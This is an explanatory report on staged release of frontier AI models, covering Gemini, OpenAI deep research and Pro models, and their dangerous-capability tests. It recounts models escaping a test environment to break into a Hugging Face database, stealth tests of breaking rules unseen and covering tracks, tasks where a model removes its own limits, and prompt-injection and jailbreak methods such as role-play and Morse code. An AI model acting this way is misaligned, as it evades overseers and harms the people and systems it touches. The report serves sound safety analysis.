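# Staged release of frontier AI models: extra safety testing, subscriber-only research modes and vetted access

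## What staged release is and how it works

Staged release means opening an AI model to successively larger groups of users, with a decision before each step. Google released its Gemini 4 Carbon model this way in autumn 2026. Some cybersecurity teams got it on 28 October, while Google was still testing its safeguards, according to Khaleej Times' *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model with cybersecurity focus* (2026). Thirteen days later, Google opened it to paying developers, businesses and subscribers to its $100-a-month AI Ultra plan, according to The News International's *Google brings its most powerful AI model to paying subscribers*.

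Developers release models in stages for two main reasons. The first is that some abilities help attackers as well as defenders. A model that can find a flaw in hospital software, for example, helps whoever uses it first. Carbon's first users belonged to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, which gives governments, healthcare providers, telecommunications firms and similar organisations early access so that they can repair their systems before new threats arrive. The second reason is that tests before release miss some problems, and a developer can watch a few hundred users more closely than a few hundred million.

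### The usual steps

A release usually begins inside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages: research, where the model runs in sealed-off computing environments called sandboxes; internal deployment, where employees use it for practical work; and external deployment. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. Until external deployment, the developer has full control over the model and can retrain it, add monitoring, take it away from staff or never release it.

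*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI used some of these options on a model trained for long-running tasks. Limited use by staff revealed failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole runs and then restored access for some staff. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can predict every behaviour, so a developer also needs to monitor real use and keep the ability to pause or roll back access.

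A model used only inside the company that developed it can still harm outsiders. In July 2026, versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails and a more capable unreleased model escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. The public never had access to these models (Transformer, *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*). Staged release limits who can use a model, but this incident did not require a malicious user.

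The developer usually gives the model next to a small group of outside testers it has picked. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company normally assesses a new frontier model's dangerous capabilities before anyone outside Google gets it. Google may skip this assessment for a small private release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if its internal reviewers judge that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had dangerous capabilities. At this point the developer can still retrain the model, and it can end a tester's access without disrupting any customers.

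The developer next gives access to vetted organisations, whose identity or purpose it has checked. It knows who they are, can adjust safeguards in response to what they report, and can cut off one organisation without affecting the others. When access widens to paying subscribers, the developer loses most of that knowledge, but it can still tighten refusals, lower daily limits, suspend accounts or withdraw the model. It keeps these technical powers at general availability, when any customer can use the model, free or paid, but using them disrupts more because many people and products by then depend on the model.

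The order of release varies. Google planned to release Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon's predecessor, first to cyber defenders, then to paying developers and AI Ultra subscribers together, and then to a wider public, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. The last step may have no date. When Carbon reached subscribers, it was unclear whether or when free users would get it, The Free Press Journal's *Google Brings Gemini 4 Carbon To AI Mode In Search* noted.

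The developer can adjust and withdraw access in these ways only if it hosts the model. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run it. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, every request has to pass through those servers. Toh and Jain (2026) write in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the developer can then monitor use, limit its rate, spot unusual activity, investigate abuse, update safeguards, revoke access and shut the model down. If the developer publishes the weights, it can do none of this to downloaded copies, and anyone who has a copy can remove the safeguards. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 in computing.

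Hosting a model does not fully prevent misuse either. Toh and Jain describe another experiment, in which researchers removed a closed model's protections through the developer's own fine-tuning service. A host can, however, detect such a customer and close the account. Closing the account blocks further requests but cannot take back an exploit that the user has already obtained. It also offers no protection if someone steals the weights, so Google recommends a level of security for the weights alongside each of its main capability thresholds.

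### Why one variant can be riskier than its sibling

Developers often sell several variants of a model that come from the same original training run but differ in what they can do. Part of the difference comes from thinking time. Reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer, and a variant that is allowed more text can try more approaches and check more of its work. The News International reported that Carbon uses more tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, than Argon does to explore a problem and check the result. The extra thinking helps with a bug that runs through several parts of a program, and would presumably help with an attack that has many steps.

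Tools matter in a similar way, because a model that can run code or search the web can carry out tasks it would otherwise only describe. Google tries to account for both by testing models with extra computing time and supporting software, so that the results reflect the systems people are likely to build.

Further training can widen the gap. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* reports that Google trained Deep Think, a slower research mode for hard problems, with additional reinforcement learning (training by reward) on multi-step reasoning and theorem proving. Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a version of Gemini 3.5 Flash specialised for finding and repairing software flaws, allows a more direct comparison. In Google's test on V8, a widely used JavaScript engine, the cyber variant found 55 confirmed vulnerabilities and the ordinary model found 47 (Quartz, 2026), a modest gain of 17% on a single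 piece of software. *Google Released Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber AI* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Google still restricted the variant to governments and trusted partners, on the grounds that the technology has both defensive and offensive uses.

The remaining source is a lack of safeguards. Researchers measuring a model's capabilities often use a "helpful-only" variant, which lacks the public version's guardrails. This variant may have no more knowledge than the public version, but it refuses far fewer requests.

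Because of these differences, developers have to decide when a new variant needs new tests. Google treats two versions as the same model if their basic capabilities come mainly from the same original training run. After each round of further training, it compares the new version with the last one it fully assessed. It looks at size, origin and general benchmark scores, and sometimes runs short versions of its dangerous-capability tests. It does a full reassessment only if it judges that the new version is materially more capable and that the increase could undermine its earlier grounds for accepting the risk.

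### What a price filters and what vetting filters

A paid gate limits access by subscription price. The Free Press Journal reported that to use Carbon in AI Mode, the conversational part of Google Search, a user had to have an AI Ultra subscription and a personal Google account, be at least 18, and live in a country where Google offered the service. Google also capped daily use. None of these conditions concerns what the user wants the model for. A high price reduces the number of users, which saves computing capacity and leaves fewer accounts to monitor, and it links each account to a means of payment. It does very little to stop a criminal group that expects to earn more than $100 a month. Developers could use the model without a subscription by paying $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

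Developers grant vetted access only after checking the user's identity, organisation or purpose. The Fairwind programme has more than 650 partners and gives priority to governments, national cybersecurity authorities, operators of critical infrastructure and large technology platforms, according to Diario TI's *Google presenta Gemini 4 Carbon y lo reserva primero a defensores*. Partners must run background checks, log each employee's use and adopt phishing-resistant sign-in. Google forbids them to pass on their access or create malware.

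These conditions address the obvious weakness of vetting, that an approved organisation may employ a careless or dishonest person or lose a password to one. Unlike charging for access, vetting shuts out honest people who have no institution to vouch for them, such as independent security researchers.

### From a test result to a release decision

Each developer publishes a safety framework that sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do when it finds them. The framework includes capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must apply stronger protections. A Google model crosses the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for example, if it gives people with low to medium resources enough extra help, or uplift, to add to expected harm on a severe scale. Google measures uplift against what the same people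 could do without generative AI.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability levels. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one at the Critical level could open new ones. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before it deploys a model at either level, and also during development if the model is at the Critical level.

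Developers test at intervals, so a model could pass a capability threshold between one assessment and the next. Google therefore sets alert thresholds a little below its capability thresholds. Its Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the capability threshold, according to a summary in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google analyses how close it is to the capability threshold and draws up a response plan. The plan usually consists of stronger protections, but Google may move the alert threshold instead if it judges that the model is still far from the capability threshold.

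The protections, called safeguards, consist of training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring use and banning accounts. Developers test them through red teaming, in which testers try to make a model or its safeguards fail, often with "jailbreaks", prompts that get round the refusals. The developer then sets out its evidence in a safety case, a written argument that a given deployment is acceptably safe.

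The word "given" is the formal basis for staged release. Google counts the scope of a deployment as evidence, reasoning that a small private release may pose much less risk than a public one. The same model with the same safeguards can therefore pass the assessment for release to a few hundred partners but fail it for public release. Google also considers what its competitors offer. If another company's public model is just as capable and has weaker protections, Google's release adds little risk. This reasoning about marginal risk is sound, but it also means that one poorly protected model on the market makes the next release easier to justify.

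OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra illustrates the whole sequence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an expert-led test in which the model found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and linked them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer as soon as the browser opened a file. Based on this and other results, OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks and strengthened the safeguards. In jailbreak tests, Astra then refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on classifiers and monitoring to catch the rest. It judged this enough for a release, but planned to open advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers first and to more defenders afterwards.

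The people who decide whether to release a model work for the developer or sit on its board. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. They sometimes decide against a release. In November 2026, OpenAI said it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

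### From withheld weights to limited use

OpenAI introduced staged release to the field with GPT-2, a text generator it announced in February 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. OpenAI said people could use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale, so at first it published only a version with 124 million parameters. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model in November. By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It found staged release useful enough to recommend to other developers, but warned that synthetic text was hard to detect reliably.

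The nine months gave OpenAI and outside researchers time to study the smaller versions before the largest came out. But OpenAI couldn't reverse any step, because each one meant publishing the model's weights. It released a larger model at each stage but didn't change who could download it.

Irene Solaiman, who had worked on the GPT-2 release at OpenAI, later placed this approach on a gradient that runs from fully closed models through gradual release, hosted access, API access and downloadable weights to fully open models. As Toh and Jain summarise the argument, each position trades control against openness. Toby Shevlane gave the name "structured access" to arrangements in which the developer offers a model's capabilities through a controlled interface, and so can enforce rules of use, monitor activity and revoke access.

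The largest American developers have moved towards Shevlane's model. In 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, through a hosted interface with a waiting list, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now routinely keep the weights of their most capable models private. They stage use of the models by controlling who may send requests, how many they may send, which tools are available and which requests the model refuses. Two customers with different access can therefore get different answers to the same question from the same weights. Developers can also reverse a step, which was impossible with GPT-2.

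Toh and Jain accept hosted, accountable access for frontier systems but object to letting companies set the terms. They propose that national AI safety institutes or a standards body assign each system to an access tier, based on evidence the developer must supply.

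## OpenAI's deep research and Pro models: the highest-paying subscribers first

OpenAI launched deep research on 2 February 2025 for subscribers to Pro, its most expensive ChatGPT plan at $200 a month. Deep research is a mode for questions that would take a person hours of reading to answer. The model takes 5 to 30 minutes to search the web, read text, images and PDFs, analyse data with Python code, and write a report with citations. *Introducing deep research* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained the model by reinforcement learning on hard browsing and reasoning tasks, so that it learned to plan a search and to backtrack when a line of enquiry failed.

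Deep research ran on an early version of o3, a reasoning model OpenAI had not yet released. It scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of more than 3,000 expert-level questions, compared with 9.1% for OpenAI's earlier o1, although deep research had the advantage of web access and Python.

Pro subscribers could make 100 queries a month. OpenAI expected to add the $20-a-month Plus plan in about a month, provided that "all safety checks" continued to meet its standards. It added Plus after 23 days, and eWeek's *OpenAI Expands Deep Research to All Paying ChatGPT Users* reported the limits at the time. Free users got access in April.

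| Date in 2025 | Who gained access | Queries per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February | Pro subscribers outside the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area | 100 |
| 5 February | Pro subscribers in those countries | 100 |
| 25 February | Plus, Team, Enterprise and Edu subscribers | 10 (Pro rose to 120) |
| 24 April | Free users | 5 (Pro rose to 250, the other paid plans to 25) |

The April limits include queries to a cheaper "lightweight" version built on a smaller model, o4-mini. ChatGPT switched users to this version once they had used up their allowance of the full one.

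### What OpenAI tested

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions on a web page for a model to read and follow. The attacker might make the model recommend a certain product or leak a password that the user has pasted into the conversation. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes a new test with five types of attack, each in a text version and one with images. Before the new safety training, between 1.5% and 4% of the text attacks worked, depending on the type. Afterwards, four types never worked, and the fifth, which tried to put a random location into the answer, worked once in 197 attempts.

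The image attacks had worked more often, between 5% and 19% of the time. After training, only one type still worked, once in 38 attempts. These samples were small, and an attack that fails all 39 times it is tried could still have a true success rate as high as about 7%. OpenAI expected real attackers to use more advanced methods than its test did, so it also stopped deep research from constructing web addresses. Attackers could then no longer use an injected instruction to send out a password hidden in a link.

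The privacy tests covered the risk that a tool good at gathering facts can put together a person's address, relatives and past activities, which may be scattered over many websites. OpenAI wrote 55 test prompts by hand and generated another 200. The released version scored 0.96 on the handwritten prompts and 0.98 on the generated ones, where 1.0 means that it followed the personal-data policy every time. A version without the safeguards scored 0.69 and 0.78. To limit the risk from running code, OpenAI gave the Python tool no internet access and ran it in the same sandbox that GPT-4o already used.

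Outside red teamers still got past some refusals with role-play, euphemisms, Morse code and deliberate misspellings. One red teamer used deep research to find the social media and communication channels of a group with a history of promoting violence. On the hardest prompts from earlier red teaming of o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, deep research gave safe answers half the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o (47%) and less often than o1 (62%).

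OpenAI also tested for dangerous capabilities. Its Preparedness Framework, which it has since revised, rated models as Low, Medium, High or Critical in four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI could deploy only models that rated Medium or below with safeguards in place. Deep research rated Medium in all four categories and was the first OpenAI model to reach Medium in cybersecurity.

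OpenAI based the cybersecurity rating on more than 100 "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden string of text. OpenAI counted an exercise as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded. With web access, deep research solved 91% of the college-level exercises and 70% of the professional ones, compared with 55% and 47% without it.

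Web access greatly raised the model's scores on hacking exercises, largely because the exercises and many of their solutions were public. When OpenAI removed the attempts in which the model had found hints or answers online, the success rate for a single attempt fell from 56.8% to 39% at college level and from 29.6% to 17.7% at professional level. Those rates were within the margin of error of the results without browsing. The main improvement was in the model itself, which scored nearly three times as high as o1 on the college-level exercises even without browsing.

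OpenAI rated deep research Medium for biological risk because it found that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. Several tests suggested that OpenAI's models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help, which would have raised the rating to High. On 350 questions about fixing problems in virology experiments, a version without the final safety training scored 62%, above the average for human experts. But when OpenAI asked for written corrections to 108 faulty laboratory protocols, the best version scored 28%, below the median of 42% for 19 scientists with PhDs.

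In the persuasion category, OpenAI's safety argument depended partly on usage limits. Human raters found deep research's arguments more persuasive than a typical human's about 80–90% of the time, but OpenAI reasoned that the mode was a poor tool for mass persuasion because it was slow, expensive to run and had "low rate limits". That reasoning makes sense for propaganda, which needs volume, but would not work for biology, where a single good answer could be enough.

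### The launch came before the system card

OpenAI published the system card on 25 February, the day Plus subscribers got access. In the Fortune article *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) described this as a failure to publish on time. They quoted Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, who found it "particularly disappointing" that AI companies' safety reports lagged behind their releases. The companies had promised such reports to the Biden administration in 2023 and later under a G7 code of conduct.

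The criticism had begun within days of the launch. Mowshowitz (2025), in *We're in Deep Research*, pointed out that OpenAI had published a system card for o3-mini, then two days later released a product built on the full o3 with no system card. He considered this strongly against the spirit of the company's commitments. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, could not tell from the announcement whether any red teaming had taken place. He supported gradual deployment but said it did not mean "anything goes" at $200 a month.

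OpenAI replied on 3 February in an addendum to its launch post. It wrote that it had completed safety testing, Preparedness evaluations and governance reviews before the launch, that the early o3 had rated Medium, and that it would publish a system card when Plus users got access. Mowshowitz, who received the same statement, also learned that OpenAI tested a model before even a limited release. But it considered itself bound to publish the results only when the model reached Plus users, free users or developers using its programming interface (API), so a release to Pro subscribers alone did not require publication.

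OpenAI kept its promise and the delay was short, but the distinction it drew is hard to defend on safety grounds. As Mowshowitz noted, anyone could pay the $200, and a determined user could open several accounts to get round the query limit. Outsiders had as much reason to want the biology results on 2 February as on 25 February. Mowshowitz conceded that the mode was probably mostly harmless because it was slow and had low limits. He was more worried about how OpenAI would act under greater pressure.

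OpenAI used the weeks in between for further human probing and automated testing of selected risks, after its earlier work had shown ways to improve its methods. It reported all the results together, so it is hard to tell what the extra testing contributed.

### o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro

OpenAI went further with its Pro models and published no separate system card. On 10 June 2025, it released o3-pro, a version of o3 that thinks for longer, to Pro and Team subscribers and API developers. Enterprise and Edu customers were due to get it a week later. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* refer readers to the o3 system card for safety details because o3-pro "uses the same underlying model as o3". OpenAI had concluded in that card that o3 did not reach the High level in any category it tracked.

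According to the same release notes, expert reviewers preferred o3-pro to o3 in every category tested, and it did better on academic benchmarks. The extra thinking could have strengthened dangerous abilities as well. Brundage objected that companies publish "system" cards precisely because the model isn't the only thing that matters. He thought that if OpenAI had judged a full assessment to be a poor use of time, it should have said so.

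OpenAI gave a fuller explanation for GPT-5 Pro, which it offered to Pro and Team subscribers in August 2025. GPT-5 Pro was GPT-5 Thinking, the family's reasoning model, run with "parallel test time compute", which uses extra computing power to follow several lines of reasoning at once. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) called the safety results for GPT-5 Thinking "strong proxies" for the Pro setting, and the company did not rerun the tests.

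OpenAI made an exception for biology. GPT-5 Thinking was close to the High threshold there, and OpenAI acknowledged that parallel computing could raise scores further. It therefore ran the biological tests on GPT-5 Pro as well, and included them in its report on GPT-5 Thinking. As a precaution, it treated GPT-5 Thinking as High with or without the extra computing and applied the corresponding safeguards.

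The proxy argument is fairly convincing for refusals. More than 400 outside testers had spent over 5,000 hours on GPT-5 Thinking and its safeguards, and there is no obvious reason the same model would be much more likely to help an attacker when it runs in parallel. The argument is less convincing for dangerous capabilities, although OpenAI's hacking tests already counted the model as successful if any of 12 attempts worked, which covers part of what a parallel setting adds.

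The smaller GPT-5 Thinking mini did noticeably better than GPT-5 Thinking in simulated attacks on computer networks, though neither came near the High threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI thought this was probably because the larger model typically made shorter attempts. The result suggests that how much work a model does can matter more than its size.

The practice continued into 2026. Parv Mahajan and a co-author noticed it by accident when they ran a set of biology research tasks on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking. The run cost them $6,000 and produced markedly higher scores. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), they reported finding no published safety tests for either GPT-5.2 Pro or its successor, GPT-5.4 Pro. They thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because of OpenAI's existing safeguards, but they were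 concerned that outsiders could no longer see how capable the best available system was.

One reader of their post defended OpenAI's approach. Anyone can roughly imitate a Pro model, the reader argued, by asking the standard model the same question many times and having a model choose the best answer. A standard model that is safe to release should therefore also be safe when used this way. The argument holds only if the tests of the standard model include this kind of use, and OpenAI's decision to test GPT-5 Pro separately in biology suggests that it did not want to assume this.

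### Computing power, revenue and safety

Three reasons could explain why OpenAI served its highest-paying subscribers first. The one it stated most plainly was computing power. OpenAI called deep research "very compute intensive" and said that researching a query for longer used more computing. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the product as 50 cents of compute for $500 of value. That was more a slogan than an accounting estimate, but it fits the query limits well. At 50 cents each, 100 queries a month would cost OpenAI $50, which a $200 subscription covers but a $20 one does not. The 10 queries that Plus subscribers got would cost $5.

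Later decisions fit this explanation too. OpenAI gave free users deep research when it had a cheaper version, and said that version let it raise the limits. In April 2025 a Pro subscriber paid ten times as much as a Plus subscriber and got ten times as many queries. Developers pay for the extra computing directly. DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.4 Thinking challenge Google’s Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* lists GPT-5.4 Pro at $30 per million input tokens and $180 per million output tokens, 12 times the price of GPT-5.4.

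The revenue motive is an inference, since OpenAI did not say that it held deep research back from cheaper plans to sell more Pro subscriptions. But a popular feature that only one plan offers is a good reason to buy that plan, and one early user quoted by Mowshowitz would have kept paying $200 a month for deep research alone.

OpenAI gave a safety reason for the timing of the wider release, but not for the price. It planned to monitor the Pro release closely, test more rigorously and add Plus users only if the results were good enough. It did not claim that people who pay $200 are less likely to misuse a model. By September 2026, monitoring added 20% to OpenAI's computing costs, according to The Next Web (2026). The release notes for o3-pro gave no safety reason for starting with Pro and Team subscribers.

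It is unclear whether any research mode is still exclusive to the top ChatGPT plan in late 2026. Deep research has been available to free users since April 2025, and GPT-5 Pro was available to Team and Pro subscribers from the start. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, The Next Web reported that a Pro version would be available to "paid tiers", without specifying which ones.

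## Gemini 2.5 Deep Think: what the extra safety tests measured

Google ran its full set of dangerous-capability tests on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a slower research mode of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one of the results led it to add safeguards before the release. OpenAI, by contrast, released o3-pro based on tests it had run on o3.

Google announced Deep Think in May 2025 and wrote in the blog post *Gemini 2.5* that it was taking "extra time" to run more safety tests and consult experts. Meanwhile, trusted testers would use the mode through the API. Subscribers to AI Ultra, Google's most expensive plan, got access on 1 August, with a fixed number of prompts a day, according to Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app*. The plan then cost $249.99 a month, 9to5Google reported. Google describes Deep Think as experimental on its help page and warns that it may suspend the mode without notice.

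### Parallel thinking and the Olympiad version

Deep Think follows several lines of thought at once, compares them, and can revise or combine them before it answers. Google calls this parallel thinking. An ordinary reasoning model follows only one line, so if it makes an early mistake, it has to notice and go back. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* likens parallel thinking to earlier techniques such as self-consistency, in which a model answers the same question many times and the most common answer is chosen. The additional reinforcement learning taught the model to make good use of the extra lines of thought, and Google also gave it a curated collection of solutions to mathematics problems.

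Deep Think scored much higher than 2.5 Pro on general benchmarks. Without tools, it scored 34.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 21.6% for 2.5 Pro. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, it scored 87.6%, compared with 74.2%. On the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students, it scored 60.7%, enough for a bronze medal, while 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%.

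The Olympiad scores are some evidence, at least in mathematics, against the argument that anyone can imitate a research mode by running the standard model many times. Deep Think scored about twice as high in a single attempt as 2.5 Pro did in the best of 32 attempts. The comparison is rough because Google evaluated Deep Think itself and took the 2.5 Pro result from MathArena, a public leaderboard.

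Google had an even stronger version. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that it solved five of the six Olympiad problems within the contest's time limit of four and a half hours. The Olympiad's own graders gave it 35 of 42 points, a gold-medal score. Google shared this version only with a small group of mathematicians and academics, while subscribers got a faster variation. On launch day, Google's Logan Kilpatrick first announced that subscribers were getting the gold-medal model, then corrected himself in a post that Willison (2025) quotes.

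The most capable version, which was the gold-medal Olympiad version, therefore went to the fewest people. Google explained that this version took hours to work through a problem and that the company wanted to learn how it could help researchers. Google did not give safety as the reason. The Deep Think model card has no separate dangerous-capability results for this version.

### How the early-warning tests worked

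Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), which applied at the time, set out Google's plan to test its most powerful models regularly, and also to test any of them that might show an exceptional increase in capabilities. Google ran the full tests on Deep Think because of "exceptional differences" from the 2.5 Pro models it had already assessed. It did not define "exceptional", but a model that doubles its predecessor's Olympiad score could reasonably qualify.

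The tests covered weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, and the ability to evade human control. In each area, Google compared the results with its alert threshold and its capability threshold, which it calls a Critical Capability Level. Google tested Deep Think without the safeguards it later added, so refusals were less likely to hide what the model could do.

The tested version differed slightly from the one subscribers got. Google had changed the prompt that guides the model's thinking and adjusted its servers to handle longer answers, but did not believe either change affected the assessment. Staff read a sample of the transcripts, with help from Gemini 2.5 Pro, to look for software bugs and cases where the model had cheated on a task. They found no invalid experiments.

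### Knowledge about weapons

A model would reach the capability threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it substantially increased the ability of attackers with few resources to cause mass casualties. The increase would have to come from significant help with scientific protocols that have both peaceful and harmful uses.

Google started with multiple-choice questions from three outside benchmarks, covering problems in virology experiments, laboratory protocols, DNA cloning, genetic sequences, and the biology and chemistry behind weapons of mass destruction. Google ran each benchmark 100 times and shuffled the answer choices so that luck or a bias toward the first option would not distort the score. Deep Think scored higher than all earlier Gemini models on every benchmark.

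A low score on such questions would have been reassuring, because a model that can't answer them probably lacks knowledge that an attacker needs. A high score is harder to interpret, because an attacker needs more than this knowledge.

Experts then graded the model's written answers to open-ended questions about biological, radiological and nuclear topics. Google left chemical weapons out of this test and relied on outside testers to cover them. The questions ranged from ones a layperson might ask to ones that would challenge a specialist with a PhD and many years of experience. Deep Think's answers were often more detailed, and sometimes more accurate, than earlier models' answers to the same prompts. Some were precise and realistic enough that a person might be able to act on them. But the model did not consistently or completely help with all the bottlenecks, the difficult steps an attack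 depends on.

Google had reached almost the same conclusion about 2.5 Pro. According to the AI Agent Index, a database of AI systems hosted at MIT, Google found that 2.5 Pro had not reached the capability threshold and that no Gemini model at the time consistently or completely enabled progress through the key bottlenecks. Google added another test for Deep Think.

Eight internal and seven external experts red-teamed specific attack scenarios, which Google had chosen because of early signs from its other tests. They assessed everything that an attacker with few resources would need from start to finish. Google then asked them how much more likely a motivated attacker would be to succeed with the model's help, and how much time the attacker would save. The experts disagreed about the chances of success without AI, but they estimated that Deep Think provided substantial uplift over web searches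 in some parts of the process. Google concluded that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold mainly because of these estimates and the model's general capabilities.

It is unclear whether a change in the model or in the test triggered the alert. If 15 experts had probed 2.5 Pro in the same way, they might have triggered it too. Google wrote that its evolving methods had made it better at identifying uplift. The estimates were expert opinions, not measurements of what anyone achieved with the model. Google withheld the scenarios to prevent misuse and did not publish the estimates, so outsiders can't tell how large a "substantial" uplift was.

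Independent groups selected by Google also tested the model using their own methods, but only interim results were available at launch. The groups found that Deep Think handled complex questions well, planned better than earlier models and sometimes gave specific, usable technical information. However, its answers varied and occasionally contained mistakes that only an expert would notice. Those mistakes matter a great deal because the attacker in Google's definition may have nobody to check the answers.

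### Cyberattacks

Google had two capability thresholds for cyberattacks. A model would reach the autonomy threshold if it could drastically reduce the cost of attacking poorly defended organisations, for example by carrying out whole attacks on its own. It would reach the uplift threshold if its help cut the cost of high-impact attacks to a tenth or less.

Google used two sets of capture-the-flag exercises. The autonomous offence suite tested whether the model could break into simulated servers by itself. The key skills benchmark had 48 challenges, based on real attacks, that tested reconnaissance, writing hacking tools, using them, and staying hidden.

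| Difficulty | Intended level | Autonomous offence suite | Key skills benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | College student | 73 of 76 solved | 6 of 8 solved |
| Medium | Graduate student | 13 of 13 solved | 17 of 28 solved |
| Hard | Experienced professional | 3 of 13 solved | 4 of 12 solved |

Like OpenAI, Google counted a challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. It allowed 10 or 20 attempts per challenge in the offence suite and between 32 and 50 in the key skills benchmark. This rule is generous, because a model that succeeds in only 5% of its attempts has a 92% chance of solving a challenge at least once in 50 tries. The rule makes sense for an early warning, since a real attacker can often try again too. It also makes failures especially informative, such as Deep Think's failure in all 50 attempts at each of eight hard key-skills challenges.

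Scores on the offence suite's easy and medium tasks were nearly perfect, so they could no longer distinguish between strong models. Google soon stopped using the suite because it added little to the key skills benchmark, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

Cybersecurity experts reviewed the scores and individual runs, and Google concluded that Deep Think had reached neither capability threshold. Like 2.5 Pro before it, Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for uplift. The outside testers' interim results also showed abilities similar to those of earlier models.

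Deep Think was therefore much better than 2.5 Pro at mathematics but only somewhat better at hacking. This may be because the scoring rule already gives an ordinary model dozens of chances to find a route that works. Google reported a similar pattern in its February 2026 model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Deep Think mode did considerably worse on cyber tests than the standard mode after accounting for the cost of computing, and it showed no greater capability even with a lot of computing.

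### AI research and evading control

A model that could do AI research might help people build other dangerous models. Google tested for this with RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks that each take a skilled person several hours, but left out two that need internet access. Deep Think averaged 0.96 on a scale where 0 is the solution the model starts with and 1 is a carefully written human solution. Google had the model attempt each task at least 20 times and used the results to estimate what it could achieve in 32 hours.

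Despite its score of 0.96, Deep Think was still behind expert human performance overall. The tasks were small and self-contained, which made them easier for a model than most modern research. The capability thresholds were far more demanding. A model had to either fully automate AI research and development at a competitive cost or substantially speed up progress in the field, for example by doubling its pace.

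Deep Think did about as well as 2.5 Pro and stayed below the alert threshold. Google did not give the threshold's value, but it must have been above 1.27 by February 2026, because Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1.27 in Deep Think mode without reaching the threshold.

The remaining tests covered two abilities that a model would need to undermine human control. One is situational awareness, the ability to identify and use relevant details of its own setting. Many of these challenges require the model to detect that it can change its own configuration, for instance to remove a limit on what it may do. Deep Think solved 3 of the 11 situational awareness challenges.

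The other ability is stealth, which means getting around basic oversight. In one challenge, the model works in customer support and can resolve more tickets by breaking company rules if an overseer doesn't catch it. Deep Think matched human performance there. It came close to human performance on a challenge about covering its tracks and made little progress on two others, so Google scored it 1 out of 4. Google left out a fifth challenge that earlier models could solve and assumed Deep Think would solve it too.

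Google concluded from these results that Deep Think could not seriously undermine human control. The tests measured whether the model could achieve a devious goal it had been given, so they provide no evidence about whether it would pursue one unprompted. Outside testing in this area was still under way at launch. The awareness score was soon out of date. In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode almost always solved three challenges that no other model had solved consistently.

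### The decision to release

The extra tests changed Google's assessment in one of four areas. If the company had used its 2.5 Pro results to assess Deep Think, it would have had no weapons alert to respond to.

After the alert, Google could not yet tell whether Deep Think had also reached the capability threshold and wrote that "further study is required". Its framework required a response plan after an alert, which could include putting the release on hold. The framework was stricter for models at a capability threshold, requiring an internal body to approve a safety case before general availability. Google decided to prepare a safety case for Deep Think as a precaution.

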